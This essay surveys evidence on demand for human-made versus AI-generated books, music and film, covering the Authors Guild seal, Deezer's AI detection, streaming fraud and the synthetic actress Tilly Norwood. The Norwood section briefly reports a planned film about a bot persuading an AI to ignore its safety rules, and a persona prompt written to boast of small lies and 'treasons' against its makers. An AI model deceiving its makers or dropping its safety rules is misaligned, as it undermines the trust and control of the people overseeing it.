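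In March 2026, Jane Friedman, a journalist who covers the book trade, wrote in *My Concerns About the Authors Guild Human Authored Certification* that no studies showed certified books to be worth more in the market, and that publishers did not seem eager to certify theirs. A seal could still help in ways that nobody has measured. An online shop could test for an effect on sales by showing the seal on a certified book's page to a random half of visitors and comparing how many in each half buy the book.

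Publishers and prize juries have reacted strongly to suspicions of undisclosed AI use. In 2026 Hachette cancelled the American release of Mia Ballard's horror novel *Shy Girl* and withdrew it from sale in Britain over allegations that it contained AI-generated text. Ballard denied using AI herself, but said an acquaintance she hired to edit the book had. According to Awfully Big Blog Adventure's *Back to Basics 1* (2026), this was the first time a major publisher had cancelled a book over generative AI, and most contracts with respectable publishers now require authors to declare that they haven't used it. Últimas Noticias also mentions a cancelled two-million-dollar deal and a prize-winning short story that readers alleged was AI-generated.

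That September, an anonymous account on X accused the Haitian-Canadian novelist Thelyson Orelien of writing his debut with AI, on the basis of excerpts run through detection websites. Orelien denied it and said he believed the attacks were racially motivated, but France's top literary prize dropped him.

These cases show that an accusation can seriously harm an author, so honest authors have reason to want a certificate even if it doesn't increase sales. They are weaker evidence about ordinary buyers. Hachette and the prize organisers had reputations to protect and acted after public accusations, whereas a customer choosing a thriller may never ask whether a person wrote it. Publishers do not apply the same standard to themselves. Últimas Noticias reports that staff at three of America's five largest publishers use generative AI for emails, cover copy and marketing without telling authors.

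### Friedman's criticisms and the Guild's reply

Friedman's main objection was that "certification without some kind of independent verification is not meaningful". She worried less about scammers than about established authors who lie about AI or persuade themselves that their own use doesn't count. She guessed that 25 to 50% of nonfiction works now contain some AI-generated or AI-assisted text, but called this a hunch. It was based on conversations with a few small presses that run their authors' manuscripts through Pangram, an AI detector.

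People doubted such promises before the Guild's scheme began. Writer Beware's *Dear Author, Are You Human?* (2023) examined a service that charged authors $50 a year for a seal if they pledged not to use AI-generated content. It questioned whether a voluntary promise amounts to certification, and described a cover artist who had sworn that a picture involved no AI and turned out to be lying.

Friedman also thought the demand for certificates came from anger and professional insecurity, and that authors who feel they must advertise their humanity may look weak. She repeated another author's question about what readers should conclude when a book has no seal. Most human-written books will not have one, so if readers took the seal seriously, they could become suspicious of thousands of honest authors who never applied.

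Rasenberger replied that the Guild would also prefer labels on AI books, but neither Congress nor Amazon had provided them, and members had asked for a way to distinguish their own work. She argued that most authors are honest and afraid of liability that could reach hundreds of thousands of dollars, and that much of the economy depends on enforceable promises. Publishers, for example, accept an author's written assurance that a book is original. She had told Publishers Weekly that scammers seldom go to much trouble, so the fee and registration steps would deter them.

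Rasenberger is right that a signed promise can have value even if nobody checks it beforehand, but it deters a liar only if the liar has a reasonable chance of being caught. In the invented market, once readers assume that unsealed novels are by AI, an AI novel sells for $14 with a false seal and $5 without one. Someone who expects to sell 2,000 copies would gain $18,000 by lying. Damages of $200,000 would outweigh that gain only if the chance of having to pay them were above 9%. The Guild might need drafts, messages or a confession to prove a lie, because an AI-written book may have no original to compare it with, as a plagiarised book does.

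The Guild's threat to sue is weaker than the licence suggests. Rasenberger says that any lawsuit would cost at least six figures and that the Guild has no fund for one. With a $10 fee, the Guild would need 10,000 paid registrations to raise $100,000. It has certified fewer titles than that so far, many of them for free. It can use cheaper measures, such as asking Amazon to remove a book.

If readers start paying more for certified books, lying will become more profitable and the Guild will need better checks. Rasenberger says the Guild may adopt a detector once it finds one that is reliable and won't flag human writers' work as machine-written, though it would probably have to raise its fees.

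### The limits of AI detectors

Some certifiers already rely on detectors. Verify My Writing uses Pangram to score texts from 0 to 100 and awards a seal to those that score 95 or more. Friedman thinks a policy against AI is real only if someone enforces it with such tools, and she calls Pangram the leader in its field.

A detector can be useful for studying a market and still be unfair to individual authors. If it wrongly flags 1% of human-written books, that will hardly change an estimate that half of new releases contain AI text. But if the Guild ran the same detector on its 6,500 certified titles and every author had been honest, the detector would still flag about 65 books, and their authors could lose contracts.

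A dishonest author who can buy the detector can also keep rewriting a book until it passes. The statistical checks that chess websites use would not work here, because a novel has no best next sentence and a language model may write a different sentence each time a user asks.

Certifiers can look at how an author worked instead. Books By People examines drafts, and Librinova interviews authors. This is closer to organic food inspection, which covers the farm as well as the shop. It takes more time and money, and a determined cheat could ask an AI to produce rough drafts too. One software maker who commented on Friedman's article concedes that authors can fake revisions, and so sells a program that records the writing process from the first word. Authors would have to accept this monitoring before they began a book, and it could not show whether they were copying sentences from another screen.

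### Books that are partly machine-made

Even if people knew exactly how a book was written, they could disagree about whether it deserves a yes-or-no seal. The Authors Guild has had to revise its own position on which books qualify. When it opened the scheme in March 2026, it allowed AI for "researching, brainstorming, outlining, or any purposes other than generating text". Lit Hub's *The Authors Guild is allowing more writers to certify their books* called these exceptions disappointing and suggested they might be a concession to publishing executives who favour AI.

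Authors complained too. In its *Clarifications Regarding the Human Authored Certification Terms*, the Authors Guild acknowledged that "outlining" could include detailed plans that replace human creativity, and it removed both "brainstorming" and "outlining" from the definition. The FAQ now allows AI for these tasks only "at a very high level". Using AI to develop characters and plot falls outside the spirit of the scheme, even if none of the AI's words appear in the book. According to Wiggin, the British scheme of the same name still permits brainstorming.

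The Guild's formal definition still concerns only the text. An author who asks a model for a plot, a cast and a chapter plan, then writes every sentence alone, could truthfully sign the declaration while breaking its spirit. An author who invents the story, plans every scene and spends a year correcting an AI's draft could not sign, but may have had more control over what the book contains. Only the first book can carry the seal, although readers who value human imagination more than a human voice may prefer the second.

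Editing causes a similar problem. An earlier version of the Authors Guild's FAQ suggested asking whether a human editor who made the same changes could claim to be a co-author. The current version has a stricter rule that a tool may correct errors but not add text or change it appreciably. This rule is clearer, but to follow it an author has to know what every tool and helper did. If Ballard's account of *Shy Girl* is true, an author in her position could sign the declaration in good faith and still be wrong.

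A scale might suit such books better than a seal, but a score like Verify My Writing's estimates only how much of the wording is human, not who thought of the plot. Sebastian Guggolz, head of the German Publishers and Booksellers Association, warned at the Frankfurt fair that simple categories for the amount of AI used could also be inadequate. Interested readers would learn more if authors published a short account of what they used AI for, but this would depend on the author's honesty, as the Guild's declaration does.

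The present rules may also discourage scrupulous writers from applying for the seal, while less careful ones sign without hesitation. An unpublished writer who commented on Friedman's article said she was terrified of making a mistake. She asked whether she would be at fault if a program flagged one of her sentences and she rewrote it by combining its suggestion with her original.

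## AI-generated music on streaming services

Streaming provides the best evidence so far of what large audiences do when human and machine work are offered together, because streaming companies record every play. Deezer, a French service, also tests new tracks for signs of AI and publishes the results. It counts a track as AI-generated only if software produced all of the audio. A song written by a model therefore doesn't count if a person sings it, but a song can count even if a person wrote the lyrics.

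### Uploads, plays and fraud

Generators such as Suno and Udio turn a short written request into a finished song. They leave traces in the audio that people seldom hear but software can find. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) claims that the company's detector misses about two in 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than one in 10,000 human ones. If that is right, musicians have a much better test for AI-generated work than authors do, at least for generators that Deezer already knows.

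The table shows the detector's results since Deezer introduced it. The earliest figures come from Stereogum's *AI-Generated Psych-Rock Band The Velvet Sundown* (2025) and The Decoder's *The flood of AI music*, and the later ones from Deezer's announcements.

| Date | Fully AI-generated tracks a day | Share of daily uploads |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | about 10,000 | 10% |
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% |
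| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% |
| April 2026 | nearly 75,000 | 44% |
| June 2026 | nearly 90,000 | over 50% on peak days |

Apple Music, like Deezer, receives many AI-generated uploads. One of its executives said in 2026 that AI had created more than a third of the service's new uploads, according to The Straits Times' *Australia bans AI-generated songs from top music charts* (2026).

AI tracks get only 1% to 3% of all plays on Deezer, up from about 0.5% in November 2025. Deezer judged up to 85% of those plays fraudulent in 2025, meaning someone used bots or automated playback to collect royalties. If 85% are still fraudulent, people listening to AI tracks account for only 0.15% to 0.45% of all plays. The fraud rate across the whole catalogue was 8%, so most streaming fraud on Deezer probably involves other music.

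The number of uploads is a poor measure of demand because a track can reach a streaming service without anyone wanting to hear it. Making another track costs almost nothing, and a fraudster has a reason to make many. In October 2026 a court in Manhattan sentenced Michael Smith to 18 months in prison for a scheme that used hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs. He ran up to 10,000 bot accounts at once, which played his music 80.9 million times in April 2023, according to Dagens PS's *Svenska artister och AI-fuskare tvingas dela på Spotify-pengar* (2026). Spread over 200,000 songs, that would be about 400 plays each, so no single song would look suspiciously popular.

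Upload counts also don't capture all the demand for AI music. Suno's users generate 7 million songs a day, according to a company pitch deck cited in Music Times' *How AI-Generated Songs Are Changing the Music Landscape and Challenging Musicians* (2026). Even if every AI track uploaded to Deezer came from Suno, those tracks would make up little more than 1% of Suno's output. People presumably throw away most of the rest, but they may also make some songs for their own amusement and never publish them.

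Deezer keeps every AI track it detects out of its recommendations and its editors' playlists, and gives this as the reason for the low share of plays. The low number of plays is therefore not proof that listeners reject AI music either. Listeners mostly come across AI tracks by searching or in playlists made by other users. Deezer could measure demand properly by letting AI tracks into the recommendations of some randomly chosen users, labelling the tracks for half of that group, and comparing how often people skip them.

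### What listeners say and what they have saved

In October 2025 the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 adults in eight countries for Deezer. Participants heard three tracks, two of them AI-generated, and tried to say which were which. Deezer (2025) announced that 97% couldn't tell the difference, and news reports have repeated the figure since.

Ipsos arrived at the figure by counting people as failing if they got even one of the three tracks wrong, as The Verge Today explains. Someone who tossed a coin for each track would pass 12.5% of the time, but only 3% of participants passed, so something about these tracks must have misled them. Perhaps the AI songs were unusually convincing, or the human one sounded artificial. When a reporter played the same tracks to ten people, only one got all three right, but they did much better when he counted each track separately. People are evidently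 unreliable at recognising AI music, as they are with pictures, but three tracks are too few to show how unreliable.

In the same survey, four in five people said that services should clearly label fully AI-generated music. Among the 6,791 who used streaming services, 73% wanted to know if a service was recommending it and 45% wanted to filter it out, but 66% said they would listen to it at least once out of curiosity.

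*Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports the results when Ipsos repeated the survey in 2026, again with 9,000 people. Almost the same share of streaming users, 72%, wanted to know about AI recommendations, and 41% wanted a filter. So many users want to be told about AI music without wanting to avoid all of it. People also cared how an artist used AI. While 54% thought it unacceptable for their favourite artist to use AI to create a whole track with little human involvement, 45% would accept AI for production, mixing or mastering.

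Deezer commissioned both surveys and sells its detector to other companies, so it benefits from reports that listeners are worried. But a survey by the data company Luminate also found that interest in AI music fell between May and November. About a third of its respondents were indifferent, according to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026).

In the 2026 survey, 74% of streaming users thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists. Deezer compared this with its records of more than 53,000 people who joined from other services that October, and found that nearly 57% had transferred at least one fully AI-generated track. The two groups are different, and one track in a library of a thousand is little evidence of a change in taste. Still, many listeners have evidently kept AI music without knowing it.

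Deezer plans to add a switch by the end of 2026 that removes AI-generated tracks, albums and artists from a user's search results, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). How many users turn it on will be a better test of their preferences. If far fewer than 41% do, many of those who asked for a filter did not want one enough to look for the setting.

### The Velvet Sundown and Breaking Rust

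The Velvet Sundown, supposedly a psychedelic rock band with four members, released two albums on Spotify in June 2025. By the end of the month it had more than 400,000 monthly listeners. People found its songs in playlists made by other users, and some told Stereogum that Spotify had recommended the songs to them. Bots may also have added to the listener count. The band's publicity pictures looked plainly artificial, and Deezer had attached an AI warning to its music, but Spotify required no disclosure.

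An account in the Velvet Sundown's name insisted that people had written every chord and lyric. A man calling himself Andrew Frelon then told Rolling Stone that he spoke for the band and that it had used Suno, an AI music generator, but he was an impostor. On 5 July the band's official account called it a "synthetic music project" made with AI under human creative direction. By then it had over a million monthly listeners, according to Stereogum's *The Velvet Sundown Confirm Their Music Is AI-Generated* (2025).

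The Velvet Sundown's audience more than doubled while journalists were asking whether the band existed. Much of this growth was probably due to curiosity, since playing one song is enough to count as a monthly listener. Stereogum's *AI "Band" The Velvet Sundown Is An "Art Hoax" Created With Suno* reports that when the band had 750,000 monthly listeners, its most popular song had just over half a million plays, so many of those listeners had never played it.

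In October 2026, Engadget's *Spotify is dancing around its AI 'slop and spam' problem* reported that the band had more than 100,000 monthly listeners. If the true number is close to that, the band has lost roughly nine in ten of the listeners it had at its peak. But human bands that become briefly famous also lose most of their audience, and Spotify had begun keeping AI personas out of its recommendations a month earlier, so we can't tell how many people left because no human band was behind the songs.

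In 2025, "Walk My Walk" by Breaking Rust, an AI country act, reached number one on Billboard's Country Digital Song Sales chart. The chart counts paid downloads, which few people still buy, though headlines treated the song's success as a victory for AI over human singers. A song needs only about a thousand sales to appear on the chart, according to ArtistDirect's *Major Record Labels Push Global Chart Rules to Exclude Unlicensed AI Music* (2026). Reaching the top takes more, but a single enthusiast could buy a song a place on the chart for little more than a thousand dollars.

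Breaking Rust's later audience is better evidence than its chart position. The act still had around 700,000 monthly listeners in October 2026, long after the press had reported that it was AI-generated. Some of those listeners may never have read the reports, since people who hear a song in a playlist seldom look up the singer. But whether or not they know, any preference they have for human singers hasn't stopped them from listening.

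Other AI songs have succeeded on measures that are harder to dismiss. In January 2026 one topped Spotify's Swedish chart, which is based on plays rather than purchases. Xania Monet, another AI persona, appeared on a Billboard radio airplay chart and got a record deal worth several million dollars. These acts are rare exceptions among tens of millions of AI tracks that hardly anyone plays. Most songs by people also get very few plays, though, and a single hit can reach more listeners than thousands of working musicians do.

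### What the platforms do

Streaming services agree that AI music is a problem but disagree about what the problem is. The table summarises their main rules. Music Business Worldwide's *Over half of all new uploads to Deezer are AI* and Mediasat's *Spotify перестав рекомендувати понад 50 млн неякісних ШІ-треків* (2026) compare these rules.

| Service | Treatment of AI-generated music |
|---|---|
| Deezer | Detects and labels it, never recommends it, and removes tracks used for fraud or unplayed for six months |
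| Spotify | Invites artists to declare AI use; labels artificial performers and recommends them only to their followers |
| Apple Music | Relies on record labels and distributors to declare it |
| YouTube Music | Labels it |
| Tidal | Labels it and pays no royalties on fully AI-generated tracks |
| Bandcamp | Largely forbids it |

Spotify's approach differs most from Deezer's. Since September 2026, it has put an "AI Persona" badge on profiles that don't represent a real person. Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the badge concerns the artist's identity, not how the music was made. A real person can therefore upload entirely AI-generated songs under their own name without getting a badge. Artists can declare which vocals or instruments came from AI, and Spotify receives tens of thousands of these declarations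 a day, but they are voluntary.

Artists who declare that they use an AI persona lose their place in Spotify's recommendations, so those who rely on one may be reluctant to disclose it, as Complete Music Update (2026) points out. Spotify says it will look for undeclared personas itself.

Spotify also gives a "Verified by Spotify" badge to real artists, and more than 300,000 have one. According to VICE's *Spotify's New Verify Badge Will Call Out AI-Generated Slop* (2026), Spotify's reviewers look for concert dates, merchandise, social media accounts and a steady audience. These are sensible signs of a human career, but a new musician who records at home may have none of them. Unknown artists will therefore find it harder than stars to prove they are human, even though they need that proof more.

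The American radio broadcaster iHeartMedia has promised not to play songs with synthetic singers presented as human. Like Spotify's badge, the promise still allows songs written by a model and sung by a human.

Chart compilers have also begun to restrict AI-generated music. Since August 2026 a song has had to be "substantially human made" to enter Australia's official charts. The rule followed the success of a dance cover of Madonna's "Like a Prayer" by the Australian DJ Josh Fawaz, who used AI-generated vocals and drums. The cover became a radio hit and reached number two on a chart of Australian singles, according to My Modern Met's *Australia Bans Fully AI-Generated Music From Its Official Song Charts* (2026). The chart's compilers will judge songs that combine human and AI work case by case, and artists can appeal.

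The rule treats a recording as AI-generated if AI created most of its main elements, such as the lead vocal or the key instrumental parts. Hypebot's *The AI Chart Rules Ask if a Record Is Human* (2026) objects that rules like this ignore whether AI helped to write the song. The Authors Guild's seal has a similar gap, since it covers a book's words but not its plot. AI-assisted songwriting may already be common. According to The Decoder, a Rolling Stone investigation found that leading producers and songwriters secretly use AI generators because they fear a backlash. Deezer's detector wouldn't catch the resulting songs if people performed and recorded them.

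### How royalties and recommendations decide what people hear

Spotify divides each country's royalties among rights holders according to their share of all plays there, so the amount per play isn't fixed. In a hypothetical country with a monthly pool of $1 million and 100 million plays, a musician with 200,000 plays earns $2,000. If bots add 3 million undetected plays, the pool stays the same size and the musician's income falls to about $1,942. Another 3 million plays of AI music by real listeners, instead of bots, would have the same effect, so removing fraud would not fully protect human musicians.

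The pool also gives listeners who prefer human music very little control over where the money goes. Suppose two subscribers pay the same fee. One plays a favourite singer 100 times in a month, and the other leaves generated piano music on while working and gets through 3,000 tracks. At a cent a play, the singer receives $1 and the suppliers of the piano music receive $30. The first subscriber may care far more about music, but payments depend only on the number of plays. Share of plays can therefore be a poor measure of the human premium, because people may care a great deal about music they seldom play and very little about music they play often.

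Since 2024, Spotify has also required a track to reach 1,000 plays in a year before it earns anything. According to Mediasat, tracks that are probably AI-generated miss this threshold ten times as often as others. The rule makes it less profitable to upload thousands of songs that few people play, but fraudsters with enough bots can still push each song past 1,000 plays, and honest beginners who fall short earn nothing.

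Dagens PS applied Deezer's figures to Spotify's payments and estimated that fake plays of AI music accounted for 17 to 51 million kronor (roughly $1.7 to $5.1 million) of the nearly 2 billion kronor that Swedish artists earned from Spotify last year. This range is better read as an upper limit, because it assumes that Spotify catches none of the fake plays. In Smith's case, only $60,000 of the $10 million in the indictment came from Spotify, so services seem to differ widely in how much fraud they let through.

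Recommendations matter even more than payments because they determine much of what people hear. A listener who asks for relaxing music, or lets the app continue after an album ends, hears what an algorithm or an editor has selected. Spotify's recommendations helped spread The Velvet Sundown's music in 2025. Under its September 2026 rules, Spotify would not recommend the band to anyone who didn't already follow it. The band could therefore lose most of its new audience even if listeners' tastes hadn't changed.

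In 2026 Spotify stopped recommending 50 million tracks that it classed as "slop and spam", after noticing that listeners skipped or ignored such tracks. Spotify says that it was responding to its users, and complaints then fell. This is some evidence that people reject bad AI music when they hear it, but not that they would reject good AI music, since Spotify selected these tracks partly because listeners disliked them.

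For now, the large services mostly use their power to favour human musicians, because fraud costs them money and the record companies that license most of their catalogue are demanding action. These incentives could change. Spotify is already developing an AI remixing tool with Universal Music Group, one of the three biggest record companies. A service that generated its own background music could keep the royalties it now pays for other people's music, and most of its customers might not notice. Whoever controls a channel can decide how much human-made work its audience encounters, which matters politically as well as in music.

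### Background music, favourite artists and concerts

People often play music to concentrate, fall asleep or cover the noise of a dishwasher, and they may not know the name of a single performer. AI music has its best chance with this kind of listening, because listeners don't lose a relationship with an artist when a generator supplies the next track.

Favourite artists are harder to replace, because fans want new songs from a particular person. This may be why AI acts still earn so little. According to Engadget, a July 2026 report estimated that the ten most-played AI artists on Spotify had earned about $2.4 million in total. Taylor Swift's Eras Tour sold about $2 billion in tickets between March 2023 and December 2024.

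The comparison shows how much people will spend to see a singer in person when they can hear her recordings at home for almost nothing. It is unfair in several ways, since Swift is the most successful performer of her generation and ticket sales differ from royalties. But it is the strongest evidence in music that people will pay more for human performance as well as say they prefer it, and this demand resembles the demand for human chess.

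Composers of film scores and relaxing piano music, session players and people who write songs for others depend on recordings and licences, and few of them could attract a large concert audience. These musicians, whose names listeners never learn, probably have the most to lose. Deezer cites a study commissioned by the International Confederation of Societies of Authors and Composers (CISAC), which represents them. The study estimated that nearly 25% of music creators' revenues would be at risk by 2028, though CISAC has an interest in a high number.

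A concert also guarantees only that people are performing the songs, not that people wrote them. In response to the AI band The Velvet Sundown, the television producer Simon Blach formed a tribute act of four human musicians, the Bootleg Velvet Sundown, to perform its songs, because playing live is "the one thing AI music can't do". He also planned for them to re-record the songs, get more plays than the originals and give the profits to real musicians, according to MusicRadar's *This is humans versus machines, and today, the humans are rising*.

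## AI-generated video and synthetic performers

Film audiences pay partly to see actors. Video generators can now replace actors with invented faces, voices and bodies, although acting seems to be the part of a film that is hardest to separate from a person. A film without human performers can still be human-made, because people can write and direct it.

### Tilly Norwood

The best-known synthetic performer is Tilly Norwood, a computer-generated young woman with dark hair, freckles and a British accent. Eline van der Velden, a Dutch actress and producer, created the character through her London company Particle6 and presented it at an industry summit of the Zurich Film Festival in 2025, according to NDTV (2026). The company tried about 2,000 versions before it settled on a face, Kleine Zeitung's *75 Interviews gleichzeitig* reports. Norwood had already appeared that July in *AI Commissioner*,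 an AI-generated short film with a script by ChatGPT, according to the University of Melbourne's *Would you watch a film with an AI actor?*

Van der Velden said talent agents were interested in Norwood. Many Hollywood actors were furious. Their union, SAG-AFTRA, has about 160,000 members. According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Refutes the Idea of ‘AI Actors’ Like Tilly Norwood*, the union replied that Norwood "is not an actor, it's a character generated by a computer program", and accused the makers of using stolen performances to put actors out of work. Fortune (2025) reported that Van der Velden hoped people would come to accept AI "as part of the wider artistic family", alongside theatre, painting and music.

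The dispute made Norwood famous, but little acting work followed. In March 2026 Particle6 released a music video in which the character urges actors to embrace AI. In July the company announced a first feature film, *Misaligned*, a comedy drama in which a rogue bot persuades an AI being to ignore its safety rules (Los Angeles Times, *AI actor Tilly Norwood to star in first movie*, 2026). That autumn the character's website, Particle6's *Tilly Norwood*, still listed the feature and a second short film as "in development". The finished work was an audition tape, the music video and conference appearances. In late November the character was still telling interviewers that it was making the film.

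Particle6 promoted *Misaligned* by having its AI actress give 75 interviews almost at once, which no human star could do. In several, the actress froze, stared or failed to answer. On Piers Morgan's talk show, it switched from English to Cantonese for 15 seconds while explaining whether the film had any human actors, according to Zaobao's *欧美首个AI女演员受访半途 由英语改讲广东话全场傻眼*. It had begun to say that the cast were all digital but the director, writers and editors were people.

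Norwood's conversation comes from a 15-page prompt that van der Velden refined over thousands of attempts and that works with any major language model. Edwards (2026), in *AI actress Tilly Norwood hints that she can tell lies*, describes the character boasting of "very small treasons" against its makers. Van der Velden explained that she had written a fondness for little lies into the prompt. She decided what sort of person the character would seem to be, but she does not choose each sentence. Norwood is the reverse of a human singer who performs songs written by a model, because a person has much of the creative control but no person is on screen.

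None of this tests whether people will pay to watch a synthetic star. Press coverage reflects curiosity and anger as well as enthusiasm, and Particle6 profits from all three. Its website calls Norwood an "awareness project" and sells a Tilly T-shirt and an Anti-Tilly T-shirt for £15 each. Matthew Frank, a journalist at the Hollywood newsletter The Ankler, said in December that people "are not responding super well" to AI actors, according to Extra's *A.I. Star Tilly Norwood Reacts to Critics* (2026). His impression is informed, but audiences have not yet had a chance to accept or reject the feature.

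Synthetic performers have made more progress in China. Zaobao disputes the claim that Norwood was the first AI actress and names two Chinese predecessors, Lili in the web series *异人之下* and Fang Taozi in a micro-drama (a serial with very short episodes) about a woman who loses her job. Both characters appeared in dramas before Norwood had a feature to promote. Viewers of such serials may care about the plot but not the performer's life, much as people who put on background music often don't know who is playing. If so, cheap serials are a more likely market for synthetic performers than films sold on a star's name.

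### What the union negotiated

SAG-AFTRA's film and television contract addressed synthetic performers before audiences had decided whether they wanted them. *A.I. Synthetic Performer* (2024), a union bulletin on the contract, defines a synthetic performer as a character that is wholly synthetic and not based on an actual performer. A character voiced by a live performer does not count as synthetic, and one that resembles a real performer is a digital replica, which is covered by separate rules.

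According to TheWrap, the union could not forbid studios to use AI actors, so it proposed a fee for each use, which would have reduced the studios' savings. In the contract the union approved in 2026, producers accepted a principle "strongly favoring human performances" and agreed to use a synthetic performer only if it brings significant additional value to the film. A producer who wants one for a role that a person could play must notify the union and bargain in good faith.

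This protects actors whether or not viewers prefer them, but it depends on the union's bargaining power and binds only the producers who signed. The parties may also disagree about what counts as additional value. A role that no human body could perform clearly qualifies, but a producer might argue that a cheaper cast also adds value because the film couldn't be made otherwise.

### What people say about AI films

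The psychologists' experiments with "human-made" and "AI-made" labels mostly tested pictures and text. In surveys about film, people predict how they would react to the use of AI, and their answers are strongly negative.

*People Want AI To Help Artists, Not Be The Artist* describes a survey of 150 Americans whom Béchard and Kreiman recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In the survey, 81% said that human and AI art differ in emotional value. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about six percentage points, but Prolific participants may not resemble the public. The survey had not been peer reviewed when they wrote about it in Scientific American.

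The headline figure is also weaker evidence than it looks, because someone can think that human art has more emotional value and still watch an AI series every evening. In a more revealing question, respondents named their favourite work of art and then imagined learning that AI had created it with no human involvement. Just over 62% said they would like it less, 32% said their feelings would not change, and nearly 5% said they would like it more. Respondents found films, television shows and podcasts among the least acceptable kinds of AI art.

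Respondents were more tolerant of AI when a person directed it. Asked whether people who use AI to make art should be considered artists, 13% said yes, 42% said yes only if they give the AI significant guidance, and 31% said no. By the 42%'s standard, van der Velden might well count as an artist because she made thousands of attempts at a prompt, but that would not make Norwood an actress.

A larger survey, YouGov's *AI and Filmmaking* (2025), asked 1,106 American adults which of 15 uses of AI in filmmaking were acceptable. The margin of error is four points. The table shows six of the uses. For each use, the remaining respondents were unsure.

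| Use of AI in a film | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Generating visual effects | 61% | 21% |
| Generating all the visuals and sound from a human-written script | 33% | 42% |
| Writing the script | 25% | 57% |
| Creating an entire film without human actors or writers | 18% | 63% |
| Playing a role that a human would normally play | 18% | 65% |
| Replacing all actors with AI characters | 11% | 75% |

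The second and last rows describe nearly the same film, since a film whose visuals and sound all come from AI has no human actors on screen. Yet 42% call the film in the second row unacceptable, compared with 75% for the last. Part of the gap could come from people who pictured a cartoon in the second row. But fewer people object to the fourth row than to the last, even though the fourth removes the writers as well as the actors. The most likely explanation is that the word "replacing" makes people think of actors losing work. Much of the hostility in such surveys may therefore be about what happens to performers, more than what appears on screen.

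YouGov also asked how an AI-generated character would affect people's interest in a live-action film. Of those asked, 53% said it would lower their interest, 6% said it would raise it and 26% said it would make no difference. The question did not measure whether people who lost some interest would stay at home or see the film anyway because they liked the story, so the effect on a film's success is unclear.

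Young people's views vary by age. In the YouGov survey, adults under 30 were more put off by an AI character (59%) than those aged 30 to 44 (44%). But in a 2026 Luminate survey that included teenagers, those aged 13 to 17 were the exception to the general wariness. Their net interest in AI-assisted work (the share more interested minus the share less interested) was positive for every kind of media, and for films and television with AI-written scripts it was 58 points higher than among people aged 18 to 24, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US consumers are ‘more wary than willing’ to engage with AI*. People aged 55 and over were the most negative.

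One survey cannot show whether these teenagers will keep their tastes. They may become warier of AI when they start looking for work it could do, which 18-to-24-year-olds already worry about. If they don't become warier, the preference for human makers could weaken as older viewers die, even if no individual changes their mind. However, Luminate's question was about AI-assisted work, which is milder than a film with no people in it. Luminate's *AI & Media* (2026) found that viewers were most uncomfortable when AI generated the content entirely or replaced human performers.

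### The Sora app

OpenAI launched Sora, an app for making and sharing short AI-generated videos, in September 2025. It soon topped the American App Store chart. The analytics firm Appfigures estimated that monthly downloads fell from more than three million in November to about 1.1 million in February, according to IBTimes UK. Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) reports that new downloads fell by 32% in December, usually a good month for apps.

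On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. According to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, the website and app were to close on 26 April, and the service that let other companies' software use the model was to close on 24 September.

Falling downloads are weaker evidence of lost interest than they look, because they measure new installs rather than continued use and would fall even for a successful app once most interested people had it. That doesn't explain as easily why users were also spending less, as Engadget reported. Sora made roughly $2.1 million from in-app purchases, according to ContentGrip's *OpenAI shuts down Sora app after six months*. That is less than 50 cents per person, even counting only the people who downloaded it in November and February.

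OpenAI had business reasons for closing the app. Video generation needs a great deal of computing power, which all the leading AI companies were short of. *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (Axios, 2026) describes the company cutting unprofitable products ahead of a possible stock market listing. OpenAI also wound down a $1 billion deal with Disney (Field, *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*, 2026). A generator that was cheaper to run might have kept the same audience profitably. The figures suggest that the novelty wore off for many users, but they do not show that those users went back to videos made by people.

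Sora's users also differed from a film audience because many of them made the videos. A clip that someone makes from their own idea and sends to a friend has a human author and a human audience, even if the author wrote only a one-sentence prompt. People may enjoy such clips for the same reason they enjoy a friend's joke. This is another reason not to treat Sora's use as evidence of how people feel about machine authorship.

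Meta launched Vibes, its own feed of AI videos, in the same month and put it inside its existing AI app. People can come across AI video in an app they already have without seeking it out. In that respect, the millions of people who chose to install Sora are better evidence of demand, however brief, than a count of views in a feed.

### Films that contain some AI

How audiences react to AI in an ordinary film depends heavily on whether they know about it. The makers of the much-admired 2022 film *Everything Everywhere All at Once* used Runway's AI software for rotoscoping, the slow work of tracing figures frame by frame to separate them from the background. Duke University notes that the film largely escaped criticism for this, perhaps because it came out before ChatGPT and relied visibly on practical effects. Viewers may also not mind, since 61% of YouGov's respondents accept AI for visual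 effects.

Eli Roth's horror film *Ice Cream Man* had a rougher reception in August 2026. Nick Rampe, a 22-year-old graduate from Nashville, noticed that an animated segment looked odd and realised it was made with generative AI. He told Cheng, for *Hollywood Is in Love With AI* (2026), that he found it "really off-putting". Roth admitted using AI in some scenes and got a lot of abuse on social media.

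Rampe was right, but stories like his can make people overconfident, because viewers remember the AI scenes that looked wrong and not the ones they failed to notice. In the YouGov survey, 41% thought they could tell if a live-action film included an AI-generated character, as did 61% of those under 30. Blind tests of pictures and music suggest that this confidence may not be justified for long, although a moving, talking face offers more chances for a mistake than a still picture does.

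### Advertisements

People seldom choose to watch advertisements, so demand for synthetic performers in advertising comes mainly from the companies that pay for the ads. Van der Velden said in 2026 that Particle6 had grown eightfold and was "big in AI advertising", according to NDTV. Particle6 also makes films and television with partners and advises studios. Norwood's notoriety may have brought Particle6 business customers even though the character has yet to win an audience.

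An advertiser may use a synthetic performer that viewers like slightly less if it is cheap enough. Suppose a campaign produces $10 million in sales at a 30% profit margin, and synthetic performers would save $200,000. If the synthetic cast puts off a tenth of the buyers, the advertiser loses $300,000 in profit and would do better to hire actors. For a campaign with $1 million in sales, the same reaction costs $30,000, so a saving of $50,000 would justify the synthetic cast. The same preference for human performers could therefore keep famous actors in big campaigns while small advertisers stop hiring unknown ones.

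Experiments with real advertisements can test whether buyers react at all. An AI advertisement could beat a human-made one in a blind comparison and still lose customers once it was labeled as AI-made.

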